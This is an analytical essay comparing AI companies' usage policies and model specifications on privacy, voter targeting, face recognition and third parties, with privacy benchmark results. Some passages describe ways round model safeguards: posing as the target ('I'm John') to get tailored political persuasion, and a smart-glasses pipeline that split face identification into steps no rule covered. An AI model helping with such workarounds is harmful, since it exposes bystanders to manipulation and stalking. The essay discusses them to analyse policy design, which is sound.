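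Anthropic drops the review, where the law permits, for four kinds of decision that are "wholly favorable to the individual". These are paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. This exception makes sense because a mistaken refusal can leave someone without treatment, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer or the state money.

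The word "wholly" also means that a decision is compared with what the person asked for, rather than with getting nothing. Anthropic says that a partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not count, so a human has to review it. Suppose a woman claims €900 for a burst pipe and Claude recommends paying €700. The recommendation needs human review, even though an insurer might call it favourable because she would be €700 better off than with no payment.

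The list does not include approving a loan, even though the applicant asked for one. Anthropic does not give a reason, but an obvious one is that a loan someone cannot repay may hurt her more than a refusal would. The list also leaves out job offers and tenancies, which usually go to one applicant at another's expense. The exception therefore works for decisions where the person's interests are simple and nobody is competing with her, and these are only a small part of what companies want to automate.

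### The end of the blanket ban on voter targeting

In June 2024 Anthropic had a broad ban on political campaigning. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban on political content but kept the ban on voter targeting, which the company regarded as invasive. An example of voter targeting would be a city council candidate using Claude to write a different letter to each of 40,000 voters, based on their ages, their neighbourhoods and the petitions they have signed.

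The November 2026 policy also drops the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. This change relaxes an existing rule, although Anthropic talks about clarifying its rules.

A harm test about deception has replaced it. The candidate may not hide from voters that a machine wrote her mass messages, pretend that they come from someone else, spread false information about an opponent or the voting procedure, or use deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. A new section of the policy also forbids fake supporters and hidden sponsors. If her letters are true and openly hers, the elections section no longer forbids basing them on personal data.

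The deleted clause was in some ways closer to purpose limitation. People who signed a petition about a bus route did not sign it to help a candidate work out how to win their votes, and the old ban protected them from that use even if every letter was accurate. It also stopped letters that voters would have welcomed, such as one telling a wheelchair user that her polling station now has a ramp. The new rules allow that letter, but they probably also allow a truthful but alarming one about an opponent's tax plans, timed for the week a man on the list falls behind on his mortgage. Anthropic could object only if it regarded the letter as manipulation that impairs his decision-making, or as exploiting his situation, and campaigns would dispute both.

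Other clauses still limit how the candidate gets her data. If she had Claude read voters' social media accounts to learn what frightens each of them, she would be monitoring their online activities without consent to target them, which the surveillance section seems to forbid. It is less clear whether the policy forbids her from buying a list of those fears from a broker, because the clause on compiled profiles depends on whether the profile serves a prohibited use, and targeting voters is no longer one.

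OpenAI's usage policies still ban all political campaigning and lobbying, so the candidate could not use its models for any of the letters. A separate rule for the models themselves forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, such as a letter meant to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The rule even limits how a model may answer a voter who asks it to change his own mind.

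### The mayor's mobile and the alumni directory

A usage policy sets out what customers may do, but the model has to respond before anyone knows whether they will comply. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* instructed models not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was somewhere online. The rule had "root" authority, so neither developers nor users could override it.

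Whether contact details counted as private depended partly on context. If a user in Toronto asked for the mayor's phone number and email address, the model was to give her office's contact details. If he then said he meant her personal mobile, the model was to refuse, but it could offer to help him reach her through official channels if he explained why he wanted to contact her. In another example, the model listed estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, because they advertise their services and want people to call.

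None of these answers depended on who would benefit. A neighbour who wanted to tell the mayor that her house was flooding would have got the same refusal as a stalker. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the examples much better than the beneficiary test does. The mayor's two phone numbers are the same type of information about the same person, but she shares them on different terms.

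The Acme example concerns people who hold no public office. A user wanted to propose a business partnership and asked for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone who worked at Acme. The model was supposed to refuse the sensitive items, even if they had leaked, and suggest a better way to approach the company. It was also not supposed to scrape professional networking sites for names, guess each person's email address and send test messages to see which ones bounced. The employees had not invited a stranger to work out how to reach them, even though many might have welcomed news of a partnership.

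The rule was different when the user already had the information. In another section, a user uploaded an alumni directory and asked for a spreadsheet of each person's name, class year and phone number, and the model was supposed to produce it. OpenAI reasoned that reformatting a document adds very little risk if the user already has it and could do the same with ordinary software. The model was also supposed to assume that the user had permission to share the file, because OpenAI's terms forbid violating other people's rights.

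This is a harm test that counts only the extra harm the model does. It is convincing for a reunion committee with one directory, and a rule that made the model question every secretary with a contact list would be too burdensome. But the former students gave their numbers so that classmates could reach them, not for use in a sales system. Small conveniences also add up, since a telemarketer with 300 scanned directories might never have typed them out by hand.

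The exception applied only to what the user had provided. The model was not to add restricted material or infer missing parts. This limit would usually distinguish between the two former partners. Listing the threats in his messages extracts what is already there. Working out her address from scattered remarks about buses and bakeries creates private information that isn't in the messages. But he could instead ask for a table of every place she mentions, with dates, which is also extraction, and then use a map to work out her address.

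### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including minimising harm and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. That wording could cover bystanders as well as users.

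In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions of the spec and finds that OpenAI kept its "red lines", the commitments it makes for every deployment, which include never allowing its models to be used for mass surveillance. It also kept the order of authority between its own rules, developers and users. Its explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing a model from exposing private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse, though he notes that most of the key elements appear in both versions. The change probably benefits the people whose data a model handles.

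Another change may be worse for them. Users can now explicitly override the instruction to control and report an action's side effects, which used to be a root rule. These side effects often fall on people outside the conversation, such as colleagues whose addresses an agent copies while tidying a user's inbox. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that when he consulted the model Claude Opus, its answer was that the change made no practical difference.

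The new version also has guidance on using memories and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, considers this the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build agents. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or revealing private information. With memory, ChatGPT also keeps information about bystanders for longer. If the woman with the mood diary once asked ChatGPT about her sister's drinking, and months later asks for help with a birthday invitation to her sister's colleagues, the model should leave the drinking out.

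OpenAI also states more clearly whose view of a user's interests counts. A model may tell a user that she might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is close to the preference reading of her interests, except that the model may not act on preferences she does not yet have.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model about hard cases. The older privacy examples, such as whether to hand over a whole company's credit card numbers, have the same fault. A more useful example would have been a mother who asks for the address of the adult son who stopped speaking to her.

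### Users and third parties in Claude's constitution

Askell and colleagues say much more about conflicts between a business and its users. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. For example, a gym chain that uses Claude to answer membership questions can tell it to discuss nothing else and never to mention rival gyms, but cannot have it invent a deadline to rush a customer into signing or collect her health information in violation of privacy law. Whatever the gym's instructions say, Claude should tell her when it cannot help with something, so that she can look elsewhere, and give her basic safety information if she mentions chest pains. It should also not deny being an AI if she sincerely asks.

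These protections are well short of a duty of loyalty. Unlike a human agent working for her, Claude does not have to tell her that the gym across the road costs half as much. The protections guarantee her interests a minimum of protection, beyond which the gym is free to pursue its own. Beyond that minimum, the constitution mostly defers to users' own views of their interests. In a summary of the document, Anthropic says Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

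The constitution has no comparable list for people who are neither operators nor users. Its standards for a good professional do include refusing to harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf, and it compares Claude to a building contractor who gives clients what they want but follows the safety codes that protect everyone else. But building codes set exact requirements, such as the width of a fire exit, while Claude mostly has to weigh factors such as how likely and serious a harm is, how directly Claude would cause it, whether anyone consented, and how vulnerable the people involved are. Privacy is one of many values Claude weighs, and none of the constitution's few absolute prohibitions deals with ordinary privacy.

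If a landlord asked Claude to search a tenant's posts for signs that she was pregnant, this weighing should lead Claude to refuse. It should also lead Claude to help the woman who needs a list of threats for a court order, whereas a simple ban on analysing people's messages without consent would prevent Claude from helping her. A court order against someone who has made threats sets back his interests without wronging him. Flexibility helps the woman seeking the order, but it also makes the tenant's protection depend on how well a particular model judges the request.

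Much of the criticism of the constitution has been about other issues. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* describes two central objections as nearly opposite. One is that such a document is absurd and unnecessary, and the other is that it does not go far enough. The essay also raises the question of how Claude should take Anthropic's own interests into account, which matters to users and bystanders when their interests conflict with the company's.

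### Who gets the firmer protection

The four documents protect users and bystanders in different ways:

| Document | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | Rules against manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities | Consent rules and several bans |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Similar rules, and apps must say that they are AI | Consent rules, fewer bans, and notice of high-risk decisions |
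| Model Spec (2025) | Confidentiality, and a warning when a developer's instructions limit the answer | A firm rule against revealing private information, with an exception for material the user supplies |
| Claude's constitution | A floor that operators cannot remove | Weighing case by case |

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec protected bystanders with a rule that neither developers nor users could override, while Claude's constitution gives its firmest guarantees to users. GPT models may not treat bystanders better in practice, however, because OpenAI's rule protected people only from the requests it covered. It did not cover an alumni directory that the user already had, whereas Claude could at least consider what the user meant to do with the directory.

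OpenAI also relied on competition to protect users from developers. The 2025 Model Spec gave developers broad latitude, on the theory that those who restricted their users too much would lose business. A customer who dislikes the gym's assistant can join another gym, but the call handler's customers, the former students in the directory and the landlord's tenant cannot switch, because they never chose the system and may not know it exists.

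For the same reason, rules based on consent are hard to enforce on bystanders' behalf. If an app developer says that everyone in a database agreed, the people who did not agree could contradict this, but they are unlikely to hear about it. Anthropic has made one change that may help. Rijo points out that the old policy let the company act when it learned of a violation, and the new one lets it act when it suspects one. This is harder on customers who have done nothing wrong, but bystanders can rarely prove a violation.

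## What a model can know about whom it serves

Bystanders rarely find out when someone breaks the rules that protect them. A rule that depends on whose interests a use serves is also hard to apply, because someone has to work out whose interests those are. A regulator can do this months later, with witnesses and records, but a model has to respond within seconds, usually with little information beyond what the user has typed or uploaded.

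### Who is asking, whose data it is, and what happens next

Suppose someone pastes a long series of messages between two people into a chatbot and asks which of them sounds more afraid. To apply the beneficiary test, the model would need to know whether the user is the frightened person, the person she fears, or her lawyer. The account may have a name and a payment card, but the model often doesn't receive them, and people share phones and passwords. Inside another company's app, the model may have even less information. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec says that in such apps the model has "no way of knowing" whether there is an end user distinct from the developer.

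The model would also have to identify whose data it has. A photo of a face does not show whether the face is the user's, and a diary written in the first person may be stolen. A model with memory could compare the diary with the way the user normally writes, but it would then be profiling the user more closely to protect someone else.

It is even harder to know what the user will do with the answer, because that happens after the conversation ends. Sometimes the user hasn't decided yet. A man may ask for an old school friend's address to send her a card, then turn up at her door a month later.

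The user can tell the model all of this, but a false statement is as easy to type as a true one. If a model helps everyone who writes "these are my own messages", dishonest users will write it too once they notice that it works. Economists call such statements "cheap talk". They carry little information when people with opposite aims would gain equally from making them.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec seems to accept that a model cannot always know whom it is serving. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should normally assume the best and help, unless another rule prevents it. It should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, if someone who claims to run a small shop asks about common shoplifting methods, the model should list them without detailed instructions, even though a thief could send the same message. OpenAI regards any resulting theft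 as misuse by the user, which it would address through its usage policies and action against the account.

### The voter who asks a model to change his mind

In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old man with two young daughters tells the model that he is thinking of voting for Candidate X. He wants to test his beliefs and asks the model to change his view. This looks like an easy case for the beneficiary test, at least on the preference reading, because he supplied the details about himself, chose the purpose, and wants the result.

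The model was still supposed to decline to tailor its persuasion to the user. It could give him information on subjects he cared about and the general arguments that supporters of Candidate Y make. A flat refusal or a direct attack on Candidate X's AI policy would have violated OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI reasoned that people could otherwise get around its ban on targeted political manipulation by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

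Another example in the Spec shows how this could happen. A user asks for a letter to turn his neighbour John against the mayor by playing on John's insecurities, and the model refuses. The user could then start a new conversation, write "I'm John", list the same insecurities and ask the model to change his view of the mayor. The real John could send the same text.

The shopkeeper could be lying too, and so could the user who uploads an alumni directory, yet OpenAI had the model assume both were honest. The difference seems to be how much harm each mistake would do. Anyone can reformat a directory with ordinary software, so the user gains very little by lying. The father also loses little if the model doubts him, because he still gets the general arguments and can apply them to his own life.

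Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who make the father's request are genuine. Tailoring the answer then does more good than harm only if the harm from one impostor is less than 99 times the benefit one genuine user gets from a tailored answer instead of a general one. If that benefit is close to zero, even a few impostors justify the rule. The share of impostors would probably also rise once campaigns learned that the trick worked.

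The rule has a gap, though. The answer OpenAI approved still mentions what the father might care about as a parent of young daughters. An impostor could learn from it which subjects to raise with the real father and then write the letter himself.

It is also unclear how much damage a tailored argument would do. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study that the UK AI Security Institute released in June 2026. In nearly 20,000 conversations about policy, frontier models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. This weakens the case for refusing the father, although a campaign that posed as voters would have good reason to hide what it was doing.

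A model also may not follow a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's specification 79 per cent of the time on average, but less often when it was supposed to avoid political manipulation.

OpenAI kept the commitment behind this rule when it revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz found that the red line against using its models for targeted manipulation was unchanged. That commitment is too general to settle what a model should say to the father. Under the new version, models should also help users understand and decide things for themselves, which supports helping a man who wants to test his own beliefs.

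According to Cornelißen, the new version also tells the model to state its assumptions or ask when something is unclear or sensitive. In the Spec's example, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user before paying one with changed bank details. Asking works well there because the question goes to the user, and the suspected fraudster is whoever sent the bill. It would not work with the father, because the person answering is the one whose identity is in doubt.

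### Faces

Face recognition raises the same problem more sharply, because the person in front of the camera usually says nothing to the system. In 2023 Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing photo descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Blind testers wanted to know what people looked like, including themselves, people they met and people in social media posts. OpenAI acknowledged that a sighted person can learn this by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror.

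OpenAI still worried about privacy and biased descriptions. In July 2023 the *New York Times* reported that the app had stopped describing faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, and told him it had obscured them for privacy reasons. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to name people from their faces, and in the company's tests it refused more than 98 per cent of the time. The company also worked on ways to let the app describe faces.

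The line between describing and naming people is practical because a company can check it from the model's output without knowing anything about the user. The description "a woman of about forty, smiling at you" gives a blind man at a party much of what he would want to know. But he still can't tell that she is his sister-in-law until she speaks, whereas he would recognize her at once if he could see.

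In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how someone could get around such a line. They streamed video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to Instagram, where a program picked out faces and submitted them to PimEyes, a public face search engine. A language model inferred a name from the web pages that PimEyes returned. The program then looked up the name on people-search sites to find a home address, a phone number and relatives. The students tried it on strangers and greeted some of them as if they had met before. They did not release the code, and they explained how people could remove themselves from the services it used.

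The language model in this system received the text of some web pages and a request to find the name they had in common, a request a librarian might also make. The model did not have to analyze a face, so a rule against identifying faces would not have applied to that step. Nothing in the text showed that a stranger wearing camera glasses was standing in front of the person being identified.

Meta then worked on building face recognition into the glasses themselves. It had used the technology on Facebook for years, but Digital Trends notes that it shut that system down in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints, the numerical codes software uses to compare faces. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported on a planned feature called Name Tag, which would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant (MacRumors, *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial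 Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, 2026). One option was to recognise only people the wearer was already connected to on Facebook or Instagram (TechCentral.ie, *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses*, 2026).

An internal Meta document proposed releasing Name Tag at a conference for the blind before offering it to everyone. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* adds that Meta expected privacy advocates to be busy with other issues at launch. ARY News' *Meta plans facial recognition for smart glasses as early as this year* (2026) says the conference trial did not go ahead.

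In June 2026 WIRED found much of the system already inside the Meta AI app, which accompanies the glasses. *Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App After WIRED Report* says that the software would turn each face into a faceprint and compare it with a database of faceprints on the wearer's phone. It would also crop, index and store the faces it did not recognise, for later processing. Meta had never switched the feature on for the public. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that the app was on more than 50 million phones, and that a Meta spokesman called the feature purely exploratory.

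Suppose a blind woman wears glasses that identify people, and at work she hears "Tom, from accounts" as a colleague approaches. A man in a bar wears the same kind of glasses, and they give him the full name of a woman who has just declined to tell him. The software does the same thing for both wearers and serves them both, and in each case the data subject is someone else. Tom gains very little and would hardly mind, but the woman in the bar can no longer decide whether this man can find her again.

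Meta could ask for proof of disability and switch the feature on only for blind users. This would keep it from most people who might misuse it, but blind users would have to hand over medical information to get something sighted people already have. Disability is also a poor guide to a wearer's intentions, because a blind man can harass someone too. Whether the two people already know each other is probably a better guide, and a phone can sometimes establish that. But requiring them to know each other would exclude some good uses, since the blind woman may want to know that the stranger at her door is a police officer who has shown her his identity card.

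### Sharing the right facts with the right people

Sometimes a model knows who the user is and whose data it has. An assistant with access to a woman's calendar, email and past conversations still has to decide what to tell other people on her behalf. Researchers have tested how models make this decision with benchmarks based on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that information should follow the norms of the setting it came from.

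Niloofar Mireshghallah and others built an early privacy benchmark, ConfAIde, in 2023. In its simplest tasks, a model judges how sensitive a type of information is, and in later ones it judges who may learn a secret. In the hardest, it receives the transcript of a meeting in which people discuss something private before another participant joins, and it must write a summary or a to-do list without revealing the secret. In situations where people would keep information private, GPT-4 revealed it 39 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 57 per cent.

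PrivacyLens, which Yijia Shao and others published in 2024, tests how models act as well as how they answer questions. The researchers turned each of 493 privacy norms into a short story, then simulated an agent that had read the relevant emails or notes and had to write a message. Models were much better at answering whether they should share something than at keeping it out of the message. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 per cent of cases and Meta's Llama-3-70B in about 39 per cent. A company that only asked its model about the rules would therefore overestimate how well the model protects privacy.

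Both benchmarks tested models that are now old, and neither tested a long memory. CIMemories, which Mireshghallah published with another team in late 2025, gives a model an invented user with more than 100 personal attributes and asks it to write messages for her. A letter to her doctor might need to mention her medication, which would be inappropriate in a letter to her landlord. The worst models wrongly revealed up to 69 per cent of the attributes. Models that leaked less also tended to leave out things the recipient needed, and telling models to be careful mostly made them share everything or nothing.

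The leaks also accumulated. GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1 per cent of the attributes after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the figure reached 25.1 per cent, because the model leaked different things on different runs. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, but small error rates still add up. If an assistant has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning a diagnosis in any one message, and the chances are independent, it has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of doing so at least once in 200 messages. Even one leak to an employer may do harm, because the employer will remember it.

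OpenAI's October 2026 Spec calls for the behaviour these benchmarks test. In an example Cornelißen describes, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and answer fully and accurately if the user asks how it used the context.

These benchmarks use invented people, so they leave out much of what builds up in a real account. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy used real accounts for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the political slant of each answer. The researchers never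 told ChatGPT about the participants' politics, though it may have inferred them from earlier conversations. The same comparison would suit a study of leaks, since it can show the effect of memory without requiring a list of everything the memory contains.

A model could score perfectly on all these tests and still not know whom it serves. The benchmarks supply everyone's identity and the purpose of the message, and score the model on whether it respects the norms. They don't test whether it would notice that the person asking for the letter to the doctor was the patient's estranged husband.

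### Facts that someone can check

A company or a legislature can replace the beneficiary test with rules about facts that are easier to establish than a user's motives. For example, the European Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training only if the results are not shared with human resources.

Face recognition systems differ in whose faces they look for. Some compare each new face with a few people who have enrolled, while others search a database of millions to find out who someone is. A system limited to enrolled people cannot identify anyone else. It may mistake a stranger for someone enrolled, but it makes fewer such mistakes because it makes fewer comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A stranger compared with 50 enrolled colleagues has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a false match. Comparing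 that stranger with 50 million people would produce about 50 false matches.

Enrolment protects people only if they enrol themselves. If a photo is enough, a jealous husband can enrol his wife and get an alert whenever a camera detects her. Requiring the person to be present, turn her head and agree aloud would stop him from using a photo, but he could still force her to comply. The system must also process everyone's face, at least briefly, to find out who is not enrolled. Those people are much better protected if the software deletes their data immediately than if it keeps the data for later, as Meta's does.

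The system could also show results only to the data subject, as the mood diary does. The company can easily check this in ordinary operation by testing who can log in. But the woman's employer could demand to see her scores, and a controlling partner could stand behind her while she reads them. Some results also hurt people even if nobody else sees them. A personalised price may appear on only one shopper's screen and still cost her €40. The system therefore also needs a rule that nobody else may act on the result.

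A third possibility is to keep **processing on the person's own device**. If the phone analyses the woman's voice notes and never sends them anywhere, the company cannot sell them, lose them in a breach or hand them to the police. Outsiders can partly check this by watching what the phone transmits. On-device processing works well when the data is about the phone's owner. Meta's software compared faces on the wearer's phone, which might have protected the wearer from Meta but would not have protected the woman in the bar from the wearer. An update can also change what the device does, and Meta's app had put much of a recognition system on people's phones before the public knew about it.

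**Verified access** means checking customers before they can use a model. Under a July 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft offered OpenAI's models only to business customers that had registered and been approved. Customers could use the models only in the ways they had described to Microsoft, and could identify people from their faces only for uses that the registration form permitted. A customer can still lie about its plans, but its statement is more credible because it is made in writing, under its own name, to a supplier that can cut it off.

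Registration establishes who the customer is but reveals little about the people in the data, and a nurse at an approved hospital may still look up her ex-husband. It also suits companies much better than individuals. The woman who needs a list of threats for a court order is not a business customer, and she may not want to explain her situation to a software company. Microsoft's code would not have allowed the mood diary even with registration, because it banned inferring emotional states from speech patterns and made no exception for people who wanted it.

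Audits can catch some of the misuse that registration misses. Suppose an auditor checks a random 1 per cent of the hospital's searches. If the nurse looked up her ex-husband 20 times, the chance that the auditor checks at least one of those searches is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. An auditor would do better to look for patterns, such as an employee repeatedly opening the file of someone who is not her patient. Even then, the auditor sees only the search and has to ask what the employee did with the result.

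The data subject may be a better auditor, since she knows who has reason to look her up. American credit bureaus already have to tell consumers who has recently obtained their reports. A hospital or a face search company could do the same for people it can identify. This would not help the colleague at the next table in the café, because the company would have to identify him before it could notify him.

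Audits also conflict with on-device processing, because an auditor needs records of what people did, and the main attraction of private processing is that the company has none. A company has to decide whether it or its users pose the greater danger. With a mood diary it is probably the company, which is a reason to keep the data on the phone. A search engine that can name any stranger is more open to misuse by its users, which is a reason to keep records and check them.

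Some of these measures work well together. The blind woman's glasses could recognise only colleagues who had enrolled in person, compare faces on her phone, immediately delete any that didn't match, and speak the name into her ear. Nobody would need to judge whether she meant well. But the glasses could not identify an old friend who had never enrolled.

The two former partners are much harder to tell apart this way. Each has a lawful copy of the same messages, neither needs a database, and both would see the results on their own phones. The request itself is the best available clue, since a list of threats helps someone who needs protection, while someone who wants to turn up at the other's home needs the address. But the woman may also need the man's address so that someone can deliver the court papers to him, and then her request would be the same as his. A model that cannot check either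 story can decline to work out the address and direct her to a lawyer or the court, which can check her story and may be able to have the papers delivered without telling her where he lives.
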